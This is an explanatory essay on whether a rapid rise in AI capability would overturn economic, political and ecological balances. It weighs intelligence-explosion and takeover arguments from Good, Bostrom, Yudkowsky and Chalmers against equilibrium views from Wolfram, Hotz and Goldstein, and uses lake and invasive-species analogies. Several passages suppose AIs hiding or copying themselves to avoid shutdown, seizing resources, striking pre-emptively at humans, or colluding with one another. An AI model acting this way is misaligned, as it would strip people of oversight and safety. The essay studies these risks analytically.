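# Equilibrium versus runaway change: would a sudden jump in AI capability break existing balances?

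## What do "equilibrium" and "runaway change" mean in this debate?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly in the 2020s, and researchers disagree about what would happen if it improved much faster. They disagree partly about AI itself and partly about the world it would enter. Economies, ecosystems, legal systems and alliances between states all contain opposing influences that keep some things roughly steady. These influences have absorbed many new powers in the past, but researchers dispute whether they could absorb a machine far more able than people.

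One intuition is that nothing grows unchecked for long. A company that corners a market attracts competitors and regulators, neighbours ally against a state that grows too strong, and an epidemic runs out of people to infect. A powerful AI would likewise face rivals, including other AIs, as well as shortages of chips and electricity, laws, and the time it takes to build things. The other intuition comes from comparing humans with other animals. Humans dominate the planet largely because of how they think, and other species have been unable to counter that advantage. If a machine gained a similar advantage over humans within months, the forces that checked earlier powers might be too slow or too weak to stop it.

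Both sides borrow their words from physics and engineering, and often use them loosely.

### Balance, and how much of it

An equilibrium is a state in which opposing influences cancel, so that some stated quantity stays roughly constant. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is in equilibrium, and a pen standing upright on its tip is too, for an instant. The textbook definition in the University of Iowa's *Stability* distinguishes stable from unstable equilibria by the direction of the force that follows a push. In a stable equilibrium the force points back towards the start, as when gravity returns a ball that has been pushed up the side of the bowl. In an unstable equilibrium the force points the same way as the push, so once the pen leans, its weight pulls it over.

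The ball shows negative feedback, in which a change causes effects that reduce it. The falling pen shows positive feedback, in which a change causes effects that enlarge it. The terms imply no judgment, so a bank run counts as positive feedback. Runaway change is growth driven by positive feedback that continues until it meets a limit, just as the pen falls until it hits the desk. World population, for example, grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares that forecast with a 2019 United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100, and takes the case as a warning against extending steep curves. The warning is fair, but a limit is reassuring only if it comes early enough.

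Many real systems are somewhere between the bowl and the pen. A pencil standing on its flat end rocks back if tilted slightly, but topples onto its side if tilted until its centre of gravity passes the edge of its base. Near that point, a tiny extra tilt determines whether it stands or falls. This is a threshold effect, in which a small change in a quantity near a critical value causes a large change in outcome. Standing and lying are also alternative stable states, meaning two or more equilibria that are possible under the same conditions. A large enough shock moves the system from one to another, and it stays there after the shock ends, as the fallen pencil does.

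The direction of a shock matters too. A marble on a saddle rolls back if nudged towards the front or rear, but rolls off if nudged sideways. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and persistent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in 2008 that modern civilization "occupies an unstable state", in a chapter that forum readers tracked down in *What is the source of this Yudkowsky quote?* He compared an explosion of machine intelligence to a pen tipping over, because smarter systems would find it easier to make themselves smarter. Civilization has survived wars, plagues and many inventions, so it is hard to believe that it is unstable against every kind of shock. Yudkowsky's argument is closer to the saddle example, with civilization stable against most shocks but unstable against the arrival of smarter minds.

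A system can also change in one respect while staying balanced in another. A ship crossing the Atlantic keeps changing position, but the water keeps it upright. Likewise, the fact that forests and customs have always changed doesn't show that they had no equilibrium for a new force to upset, though people do argue this. Steady change in one respect may even depend on a tight balance in others, since a capsized ship stops crossing. It is just as wrong to conclude from a long, safe voyage that no wave could capsize the ship.

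Testing the claim that "society is in equilibrium" requires specifying which quantity stays constant, such as the strongest state's share of world output or the yearly losses from bank fraud. It also requires specifying the size and speed of the shock that the balance can withstand. An institution that adapts within ten years may cope with a large change spread over twenty years but fail to cope with a smaller one that takes six months.

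### Four claims that often travel together

People who expect AI to break existing balances can mean any of several things, and arguments often slide from one to another.

People who speak of runaway change may mean that AI ability will jump off its trend. This is called a discontinuity, a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, a new training method might give weather-forecasting AI fifteen years' worth of accuracy gains in one release, after which progress would resume its old pace. Farmers and airlines would benefit, but no forecasting model would be designing its successor, and no important balance would fail.

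Or they may mean that a perfectly smooth gain will cross a threshold. The board game Go comes close to a real case. AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol shocked the public, although researchers could afterwards plot steady improvement in the methods behind it, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It. A program somewhat weaker than the champion loses nearly every match and one somewhat stronger wins nearly every match, so the result flips within a short stretch of a gradual climb. Outside the world of Go, life went on. (AlphaGo did train partly on games against itself, so feedback was not wholly absent. A program that engineers tuned entirely by hand could have crossed the same line.)

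The claim may instead be that AI improvement feeds on itself, which can be true without anything dramatic following. The philosopher David Chalmers describes one way an intelligence explosion could fail to happen, in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields a 5% increase in the next generation, 2.5% in the one after, and so on (Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*). Even if the series continues forever, the total gain is only about 21%. This is positive feedback, since it roughly doubles the original improvement, but the gains level off. If such help from AI arrives gradually, it also never shows up as a jump, because the measured trend already includes it.

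Last, they may mean that existing social or technical balances will fail, which can happen without any progress in AI. Even if developers froze every model at its present ability, voice-cloning software would keep getting cheaper and more widespread, and a bank's system for identifying customers by voice could stop working. A balance can also fail because defenses weaken. If a government halves the staff of the agency that investigates fraud, fraud may rise without any change in the fraudsters' tools.

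Distinguishing these claims matters mostly because evidence against one may not count against the others. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, has found that this length has grown roughly exponentially over several years. Such regular growth counts against a jump but has little bearing on the other three claims. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point when they argue that smooth inputs can have wild results. The vocabulary can also confuse readers, because Thorstad uses "discontinuity" to mean a break in human history, which could follow from either smooth or uneven growth.

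### The runaway argument

The argument for runaway change dates back to the 1950s. According to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1959. The most widely quoted version is from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

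Chalmers and Yudkowsky both end their quotation there. As Gizmodo prints it, Good's sentence then adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Even so, his paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Later writers use three terms for the stages. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Chalmers uses a stricter definition, under which the system must be as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems, and is one possible cause of a fast takeoff.

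Good's passage stops at intelligence. It does not follow from a machine's being cleverer than everyone that markets, armies or courts stop working. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, supplied a further step. As *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) restates his case, a system that undergoes an intelligence explosion is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Put together, and with the assumptions in the open, the argument runs like this:

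1. People will build AI that matches humans at the work of designing AI.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI better than any human at that work.
3. Each gain in ability brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system, and this stays true for long enough to reach superintelligence.
4. The rounds of improvement follow one another quickly, within months or a few years.
5. Greater ability of this kind converts into greater power over events.
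6. The forces that maintain present balances cannot respond strongly enough in the time available.

Therefore those balances fail, and whoever or whatever controls the leading system largely decides what replaces them. Bostrom adds that the machine's goals are unlikely to match human values, which explains why the result would be a disaster. But the balances could fail even if the machine faithfully obeyed a single government.

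One of Chalmers's arguments for premise 1 is that evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, so engineers who can plan should in principle be able to do it faster. Premise 2 depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Machine learning trains a program on data, and people can extend it by improving the learning algorithm or running it for longer. Present AI comes from machine learning, so if present methods lead to human-level AI, premise 2 looks fairly safe.

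Chalmers expects the strongest objections to target premise 3, which he calls the proportionality thesis. Intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may shrink, as in the series that stopped at 21%, or more intelligent systems may not be much better designers. He replies that the thesis only needs to hold for one type of AI over a limited number of steps, perhaps a hundred. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the size of these returns as an open problem and sketches three outcomes: a "fizzle" in which gains die away, a "combustion" in which AI raises economic growth gradually, and an explosion. His argument for the explosion is that humans have never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI could.

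Speed is a separate assumption. By "soon after" Chalmers means within decades, and he treats faster thinking and smarter thinking as logically independent. Bostrom's model assumes much faster growth. By Thorstad's account, intelligence in that model needs seven and a half months for its first doubling, but it passes a thousand times its starting level shortly before the end of month 18, when the curve heads to infinity. Thorstad replies that such an extraordinary growth claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that even doubling every two years would take twenty years to multiply intelligence by a thousand. That seems right as a reply to Bostrom's model, but a much weaker version of premise 4 might still be enough for the argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supposes only that AI compresses a century of technological progress into a few years. Nothing in that scenario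 grows to infinity, but institutions would still face one hard-to-reverse decision after another.

Premises 5 and 6 matter most to a dispute about equilibrium, but the classic texts give them the least attention. Chalmers sees part of the difficulty, which is that the capacities people care about, such as doing science, building weapons or taking over the world, explode only to the extent that they rise along with the self-improving capacity. An AI might become superb at writing AI software but remain stuck on a task that needs a factory. The factory would then be a bottleneck, an input that limits the whole process because it cannot be increased quickly.

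Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably" when asked whether AI will cross critical thresholds and take off, and they consider it "decently likely" that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence with unprecedented speed. But they say on If Anyone Builds It that their conclusion, that superintelligence built by anyone would kill everyone, doesn't depend on this. It requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans, quickly or slowly. Thresholds matter to them because nobody knows where the thresholds are, so waiting for an obvious warning may leave little time to act.

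Showing that takeoff will be slow would therefore not refute them. But an argument that doesn't assume a fast takeoff relies more on premise 6, which now has to be that the opposing forces would fail even with years or decades to respond.

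## Why would opposing forces keep a powerful AI in check?

People who doubt the runaway argument often accept a good deal of it. They may agree that machines will outdo humans at designing machines, perhaps quite soon, and still expect existing balances to hold. At its most general, their argument runs like this:

1. A powerful AI would enter a world full of people, companies, states and other AIs, all with something to protect.
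2. As any one AI gained power, it would threaten more of them.
3. Those under threat would resist, and resist harder as the threat grew.
4. Their resistance would be strong enough, and early enough, to stop the AI from gaining much more.

Therefore the AI's power would level off somewhere short of dominance.

This equilibrium argument describes negative feedback. It doesn't require AI to be weak or friendly, and accidents could still happen along the way. Its supporters disagree mainly about where the resistance comes from, and some think little resistance will be needed.

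### Every growing power calls up an opponent

The simplest argument generalises from history. New powers alarm people, who then find ways to contain them. Nuclear weapons are a favourite example. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today, and governments have added treaties, inspections and hotlines. Some people who worry about AI say the intelligence needed to destroy the world falls every year. Those who expect AI to be kept in check reply that constraints grow along with the danger.

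The nuclear case supports premise 3 better than premise 4. The United States built the first bomb in 1945, and no other country had one for the first four years. Deep cuts came more than forty years after that first bomb, and the warheads that remain could still kill hundreds of millions of people. A capable AI with goals of its own might also hide or copy itself to avoid being dismantled, which a warhead can't do.

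A careful supporter of the view that opposing forces would keep a powerful AI in check can accept that opposition tends to arise but isn't guaranteed, and that someone has to do the opposing. But then the argument gives no one a reason to relax, because opposition will work only if people act as though it might fail.

### Living among AIs as people live within nature

In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), Stephen Wolfram, the computer scientist behind Mathematica, compares a world run by AIs to the weather. His central idea is computational irreducibility, which means that for many processes, the only way to learn the outcome is to go through every step. He expects capable AIs to be like this, so nobody could prove in advance that such an AI would never do anything crazy, just as nobody can prove that about a president.

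People have always lived among natural processes that they could not fully predict or control. They built houses and stored grain, so most surprises did limited damage. Wolfram expects AI versions of hurricanes and ice ages, and thinks people will have to arrange their civilization so that these don't matter too much.

He also argues that no single AI could become best at everything, because for any achievement, some possible computational system exceeds it. His example is the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. For any limit on how long a machine runs before it stops, there is another machine that runs longer and still stops, such as one that counts to a number just past the limit. He concludes that there will eventually be an ecosystem of AIs "with no single winner".

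The mathematics is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. There is no largest number either, yet one number in a list of five can be far larger than the rest. Whether an AI dominates depends on which systems exist at the time and what they control, so it could defeat every opponent it has while being far from the best possible strategist.

Wolfram concedes that the ecosystem might not appear in the short term, and he thinks the present concentration of AI in a few systems could make its behaviour less stable. Humans and their ancestors evolved alongside nature for billions of years, whereas AIs are new. They might also pick up a "drive to win" from human behaviour. In the meantime, he proposes an "AI constitution", a set of principles for AIs to follow, and he expects different groups to want different ones. But he also sees a risk that if AIs ran everything under a fixed constitution,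 there would be no room to patch it for unforeseen cases, as people do with human laws, which would remove a source of negative feedback.

In November 2024 Wolfram debated Yudkowsky for more than four hours on a podcast. According to the programme's summary, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI would develop goals at odds with human values, and Wolfram questioned whether it would necessarily pursue goals in that way. The blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) records Wolfram's remark that he has long been used to computers smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter too. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because neither Mathematica nor the universe makes plans that he might obstruct.

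Wolfram and Yudkowsky got closer to their real disagreement when Wolfram asked whether an arbitrary goal is lethal on average. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's account, describes Wolfram's intuition that the range of possible goals resembles the range of possible mollusc shells, each of which finds some place in its environment. Yudkowsky worries that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, a pattern AI researchers call instrumental convergence. AIs with very different goals would then all seek the same land, energy and freedom from human control.

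A commenter on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* imagines an AI with a harmless aim that needs a few decades without a nuclear war. Breaking every warhead would not be enough, because governments would repair the weapons or build new ones from stockpiled uranium. To be sure of peace, the AI would have to guard the uranium by force or persuade every nuclear power to disarm for good, and either would take roughly the power to rule the world. The example depends on how much certainty the AI insists on, since an AI content with a decent chance of success would have much less reason to seize anything. One listener to the discussion, who already expects AI to kill everyone, admits to not understanding why almost every goal would make an AI push so hard.

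### Why most neighbours don't fight to the death

Another version of the argument starts from the assumption that AIs will be powerful and will want different things from humans. Among creatures in that position, usually neither side wipes out the other. Sometimes both gain, which biologists call mutualism. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone because rodents are easier to find near the monkeys. Sometimes the two sides avoid conflict, as when swimmers move away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them. Most often the stronger creature is indifferent, as people are to plankton.

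Supporters add that greater ability needn't change these proportions. Technology that makes a neighbour easier to destroy also makes it easier to avoid or trade with. Humans might hire ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could explain the job to them, and an AI could explain jobs to humans. Destroying a neighbour also tends to become more difficult as it goes on, because desperate survivors fight harder. Supporters therefore expect that AI will probably treat humans as powerful creatures have treated most weaker ones.

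How well species have survived alongside humans depends on which ones are counted, because the total includes a vast number that have nothing humans want. Species that lived on land humans wanted have fared much worse, and many rainforest insects died out although nobody wished them harm. Mutualism also lasts only while the weaker side's services are cheaper than a substitute. Farmers used horses until tractors could do the same work for less money.

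If an AI and humanity can negotiate, the bargaining model gives both a reason to avoid war. Political scientists use this model to explain why most conflicts don't end in war, and Goldstein applies it to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. In a simple version, the two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability *p*, and whoever wins, the AI would lose *a* from fighting and humanity would lose *h*. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *h* to humanity. Both do better under any deal that gives the AI between *p* − *a* and *p* + *h*, even if they dislike each other and share no values. For example, if *p* is 0.5 and each side would lose 0.1 from fighting, both prefer any split that leaves each with more than 0.4.

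Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that deals between AIs and humans would be unusually fragile. AI abilities are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about *p*, and those abilities are also likely to change. If *p* rises to 0.9 within a few years, the AI can demand at least 0.8, whatever it promised earlier. Humans who see this coming may choose to fight now for an expected 0.4 rather than accept 0.2 or less permanently. The two sides would also lack familiar limits on fighting, such as sparing cities or respecting a border, because an AI may have no cities or borders. Goldstein's proposals include capping increases in AI capability.

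In the same model, humans' share can't exceed 1 − *p* + *a*, their chance of winning plus the loss they could inflict on the AI, unless they offer something else that the AI wants. That sum approaches zero as the AI becomes overwhelmingly strong. Goldstein therefore restricts his analysis to AIs of roughly human power, because a far stronger AI would have no need to bargain with humans, just as people who step on ant-hills have no need to bargain with ants.

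### Many AIs and no winner

If humans became too weak to resist a powerful AI, other AIs might keep it in check. The programmer George Hotz defended a version of this view against Yudkowsky in a YouTube debate in August 2023. Hotz doubts that anyone can make AIs care about people. He wants developers to release AI openly, so that many systems compete and none can dominate the rest. His optimism depends on AIs improving slowly and not ganging up.

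Hotz supports his claim of slow improvement with a calculation on his blog, geohot. He estimates that all machines together have 2 zettaflops of computing power (a zettaflop is a billion trillion calculations per second) and that all human brains have 160,000. Machines would therefore need about sixteen doublings to catch up, which would take about 65 years at one doubling every four years. He thinks an economy that doubled every two years would be "awesome", but one that doubled every day would be scary. Miessler, a viewer who thought Hotz lost the debate, takes Hotz's point to be that if AI improves slowly, people will have their own AIs and time to mount a defence.

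The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If machine computing power doubled every year, machines would catch up in about sixteen years. Yudkowsky's case doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. He cared more about the size of the gap in ability. He compared humans to planets, helpful AIs to moons and much stronger AIs to suns, and said that no number of moons and planets outweighs a sun.

Hotz uses the prisoner's dilemma to argue that AIs would fail to gang up. In the dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute have shown that certain simple programs can cooperate if they can read each other's source code, because each can prove that the other will cooperate.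 Hotz answers on his blog, geohot, that this doesn't work for programs in general, and that nobody in a negotiation would hand over their source code. He is 99% sure that two complex AIs could not cooperate this way in practice. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences would find a way to cooperate, because they would have so much to gain.

Even if Hotz is right about a single round, he could be wrong about AIs ganging up, because real rivals usually meet again. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on. With the payoffs above, a defector gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so a player does at least as well by cooperating if the chance of another round is at least one half. Players can cooperate this way without reading each other's source code, as companies do when they fix prices. Repeated meetings would also help AIs and humans cooperate, but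 only if humans could still reward or punish the AIs.

### What a check needs in order to work

Premise 4 of the equilibrium argument combines four requirements. A threat is kept in check only if an opponent responds to it, has enough ability to offset it, acts before the threat outgrows the response, and survives the first blow.

Something harmful doesn't automatically meet opposition. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923 and damaged children's brains for decades. The effect on each child was small and hard to trace, and American regulators didn't start phasing out the lead until the 1970s. An AI that gained influence by being useful might not alarm anyone either.

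Outnumbering an opponent is different from matching its ability. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move over the internet. Hotz told Yudkowsky that the crowd would have won with more practice. Yudkowsky replied that no group of humans, however long they practised, could beat the chess program Stockfish 15. He is surely right about chess, where a thousand average players together don't play as well as one good one, but extra people do help with work such as digging a canal. People might therefore hold off a cleverer AI for some time if it needed factories and power stations that they controlled.

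If a threat doubles every *d* days and the response takes *L* days, the threat is 2^(*L*/*d*) times its original size when the response arrives. Hotz's economy, which doubles every two years, would be twice its original size by the time a law that took two years passed. With daily doubling, a threat would grow about a billionfold before even a thirty-day response arrived. Covid-19 shows how much harm can occur during a delay. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December, which was extraordinarily fast. By then, official counts had reached about 1.5 million deaths worldwide.

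The vaccine still helped because the virus had left laboratories and factories standing, which an intelligent opponent might not do. In the 1950s many American nuclear bombers sat at bases that a surprise attack could have destroyed, which gave an enemy a reason to strike first. From 1960 the United States also kept missiles on submarines hidden at sea, which could retaliate after almost any attack. Yudkowsky told Hotz that a superintelligence would have reason to move against humans early because humans can build rival superintelligences. If he is right, other AIs can protect people only if they are already running and no single attack can disable them all. A thousand copies of one model with the same security flaw would not meet the second condition.

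### Objections to trusting the balance

Even where past checks have worked well, the record can mislead, because people mostly see the balances that survived. A survey of how humans now get along with other animals would leave out Steller's sea cow, which hunters wiped out within thirty years of its discovery. The bias is worst for disasters that would leave nobody alive to record them. If many civilizations each faced ten such dangers, with an even chance of surviving each one, about one in a thousand would survive all ten, and those survivors would see no disasters in their own history.

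Supporters can reply that smaller failures leave evidence. Companies collapse and states lose wars, and historians can count these cases along with the shocks that changed little. Counting both is a fair way to estimate how often ordinary balances fail, but it is much less useful for judging a shock larger than any in the record.

A balance among AIs might also fail to protect humans. Two armies can hold each other in a stalemate for years and still ruin the farmers whose land they fight on. At the end of the debate, Hotz pictured AIs fighting one another endlessly, but he expected them to leave him alone because there would be easier targets, such as Jupiter. That would no longer protect humans once the easier targets ran out.

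A better reply is that AIs would need some way to settle disputes among themselves, and existing property law might be the easiest for them all to agree on. Humans would then keep their homes and savings as a side effect, much as pensioners keep theirs without being able to defend them by force. But the AIs could instead agree on a new law that covered only AIs, so the reply works only if doing that would be harder or riskier than keeping existing law.

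Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) is a problem for Hotz's version in particular. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to the hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless governments get far better at preventive policing and at acting together. One of his examples is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. A real bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that before physicists worked it out.

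Having more rivals is itself dangerous when each has a weapon that can destroy a city. Suppose a thousand people or AIs have such a weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance of using it in a given year. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one uses it that year is 63%. With two thousand, it is 86%. The threat of retaliation doesn't do much to deter attackers who don't care about surviving. Releasing powerful AI to everyone, as Hotz favours, could prevent domination and still lead to the destruction of a city.

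Nobody has shown that a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, is possible. AI could also strengthen defence, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. The nearest thing to a test is computer security, where attackers and defenders were both using AI by 2026. Bostrom suggests that preventing black-ball attacks might require intensive surveillance of everyone and a strong form of global government, but these remedies are also dangerous, because whoever ran them would have few opponents left.

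## Does nature stay in balance, and did human intelligence break it?

People who argue for equilibrium rely heavily on examples from nature, where growth has limits. People who argue for runaway change also use nature as evidence, because humans escaped most of the limits on other apes. Ecologists and researchers who study human evolution have found problems with both uses.

### The balance of nature

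*The “Balance of Nature”* (Simberloff, 2014) traces the belief that nature keeps itself in balance back at least to Herodotus. He wondered how prey animals kept up their numbers while predators ate them, and concluded that the gods had made predators breed more slowly. In 1714 the English clergyman William Derham wrote of a "Balance of the Animal World" that kept the world full without overfilling it, and like Herodotus he saw the balance as divine and therefore good.

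Fossils of vanished species were hard to fit into this picture. Around 1855, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace asked in a notebook what it could mean to say that the balance survives when locusts strip whole regions and animals and people starve. Wallace soon afterwards proposed natural selection independently of Darwin. If such disasters are compatible with balance, no evidence could show that nature is out of balance.

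Ecologists found more problems with the idea of a balance of nature when they started counting organisms. The zoologist Charles Elton wrote in 1930 that animal numbers vary constantly and irregularly, and that each change disturbs other species whose numbers are already changing for other reasons. The botanist Frederic Clements had likened plant communities to single organisms, but by the early 1970s most ecologists sided with his critic Henry Gleason, who thought that each species spreads largely independently of the rest. In 1967 Ehrlich and Birch mocked the argument that something must regulate a species because its numbers have never fallen to zero or risen to infinity. No living species has fallen to zero yet, even one that will go extinct next year, so its survival so far doesn't show that anything regulates it. Simberloff reports that academic ecologists now think "balance of nature"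 has too many meanings to explain anything, and that some prefer the term "flux of nature".

Ecologists kept the idea of negative feedback, but on a smaller scale. Suppose a wood has 100 tree holes in which a certain bird can nest. If 60 pairs arrive in spring, they all breed. If 150 pairs arrive, 50 go without, so the average pair raises fewer young. Ecologists call this density dependence. It acts on one population in one place, and a hard winter may still wipe that population out. Birds from other woods may then recolonise the empty one, so a species can persist across a region even though any single population could die out.

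Density dependence isn't enough to support the equilibrium argument. It stops the bird population from outgrowing the supply of nest holes, but it doesn't protect the insects the birds eat, and it stops working if the birds learn to nest in the open. Simberloff also notes that people outside ecology who still believe in the balance of nature now mostly think they must protect it, whereas in Derham's day they expected it to protect them.

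### Lakes that flip

Some ecosystems may have alternative stable states, and the textbook case is a shallow lake. In its natural condition the water is usually clear, and plants grow across the bottom. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, explains how the plants keep the water clear. They hold the mud in place, take up nutrients and shelter water fleas, which eat algae. Fertiliser and sewage can add phosphorus for years with little visible effect. Eventually algae in the water and on the leaves block so much light that the plants die. Waves stir up the bare mud, fish eat the unprotected fleas and dig in the mud for food, and the algae multiply. New plants can't grow in the murky water, so the lake stays turbid.

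Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, reduce this to one equation for the rate at which the lake gets cloudier:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* − *bx* + *r* · *xᵖ*/(*xᵖ* + *hᵖ*)

Here *x* is the amount of nutrient held in floating algae, *a* is the inflow of nutrient, and *b* is the rate at which the lake loses it. The last term is recycling within the lake, which switches on as *x* passes *h*, more abruptly if *p* is large. Without recycling (*r* = 0), the only equilibrium is *x* = *a*/*b*.

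Recycling can give the lake two stable states. When *b*, *r* and *h* are 1, *p* is 8 and the inflow is 0.5, the lake can settle at about *x* = 0.5, which is clear, or at about 1.45, which is turbid. The equilibrium between them, at *x* = 1, is unstable, like the pencil balanced on the edge of its base. If the inflow rises slowly, a clear lake gets only slightly cloudier until the inflow reaches about 0.66. The clear equilibrium then disappears and *x* climbs to about 1.6. Cutting the inflow back to 0.5 doesn't clear the water. The lake recovers only when the inflow drops below about 0.39.

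Ecologists use the term hysteresis for this difference between the conditions that push a system out of a state and those that let it return. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its clear, plant-filled state in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and regained it only when phosphorus was below 0.10 (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007, *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*).

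A sudden shock can sometimes make a lake clear again when a modest cut in pollution can't. In the example with an inflow of 0.5, anything that pushes *x* below 1 returns the lake to its clear state. Lake managers have done this by temporarily removing much of the fish stock, which works if nutrient levels aren't too high.

A clear lake close to its threshold looks much like one that is far from it, but it has less resilience, which Scheffer and colleagues define as the largest shock it can take without flipping. When a system flips, people tend to blame the last shock and overlook the earlier loss of resilience. On Caribbean reefs, fishing removed many of the fish that grazed on seaweed, but sea urchins multiplied and grazed on it instead. They kept the seaweed down even after a hurricane smashed much of the coral. Then a disease killed most of the urchins and, with the other grazers lost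 years before, seaweed overgrew the reefs.

Ecologists disagree about how common such flips are. Capon and colleagues (2015) reviewed 135 freshwater papers that used terms for sudden change in their titles or keywords. Even in that favourable sample, they found little evidence of alternative stable states, apart from some shallow lakes in temperate climates. The evidence from those lakes is now in doubt too. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) used data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. Their simulations showed that if lakes had two states, averaging several years of data would separate a clear group from a turbid one. In the real data, algae levels instead followed nutrient levels more closely along a single line as more years were averaged. With five-year averages, nutrients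 explained more than 80% of the variation in algae.

Only 99 of the lakes had records long enough for the five-year averages, and a pattern across many lakes doesn't disprove what was measured at Lake Veluwe. Flips probably do happen in some lakes but are less typical than the textbook account suggests, so Lake Veluwe is more useful as an example of what can happen than as a forecast. It does show that removing a cause doesn't always remove its effect. Suppose hospitals let AI make their diagnoses for twenty years and stopped training people to do it. If a fault then forced them to switch the AI off, they wouldn't be back where they started, because the old diagnosticians would have retired.

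### How often newcomers cause havoc

Phosphorus builds up over decades, but a new species can arrive suddenly, as a new AI system could. People have moved thousands of species around the world, so ecologists can estimate how often the consequences are serious.

In 1996 the British ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed a rough guide called the tens rule. About one in ten imported species escapes into the wild, about one in ten of those forms a lasting population, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, which makes roughly one pest per thousand imported species. Williamson and Fitter used "ten" to mean anything between 5% and 20% at each step, so the overall figure could be from one in 8,000 to one in 125.

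Later tests gave much higher rates. In 2005 Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer examined the freshwater fish, birds and mammals that people had carried between Europe and North America. About half established themselves, and about half of those went on to spread, or one in four overall. A species can spread without doing damage, and failed introductions often go unrecorded, which makes newcomers look more successful than they are. Even so, one rate clearly doesn't fit every kind of organism.

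The brown tree snake is among the worst cases. It reached the Pacific island of Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. Guam's only native snake was a tiny burrowing one, so the island's birds had no defence against a snake that climbed trees at night. By the late 1980s ten of the twelve native forest bird species had disappeared from the wild there. A predator that eats only one kind of prey goes hungry as that prey becomes rare, which gives the remaining prey some relief. The brown tree snake could also live on lizards, so its numbers stayed high even as the birds disappeared.

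People on Guam noticed that the birds were vanishing but suspected disease and pesticides. In the 1980s the ecologist Julie Savidge gathered evidence that the snake was responsible, but by then most of the damage was done. The same snake is unremarkable in New Guinea and Australia, where birds have long lived with it. It was no cleverer or stronger on Guam, but it was disastrous there because the island's birds had never needed defences against it. An AI might likewise do great damage in one institution and very little in another.

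None of this gives a probability that AI will upset human society. Introduced species all have abilities within the range that evolution has already produced, while a superintelligence would by definition be outside the human range. The statistics do count against a cruder version of the runaway argument, in which any powerful newcomer must bring down the system it enters, because most introduced species do not.

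### When the air filled with oxygen

The disaster on Guam took about forty years, but microbes caused a far larger change over millions of years. The early Earth had almost no free oxygen in its air. Then cyanobacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that splits water and releases oxygen as waste. For perhaps hundreds of millions of years, dissolved iron and volcanic gases reacted with the oxygen about as fast as it appeared. About 2.4 billion years ago, these reactions could no longer keep up, and oxygen began to collect in the atmosphere, a change geologists call the Great Oxidation Event. Some estimates have the main rise taking one to ten million years, while others have oxygen rising and falling for some 200 million years before it stayed in the air.

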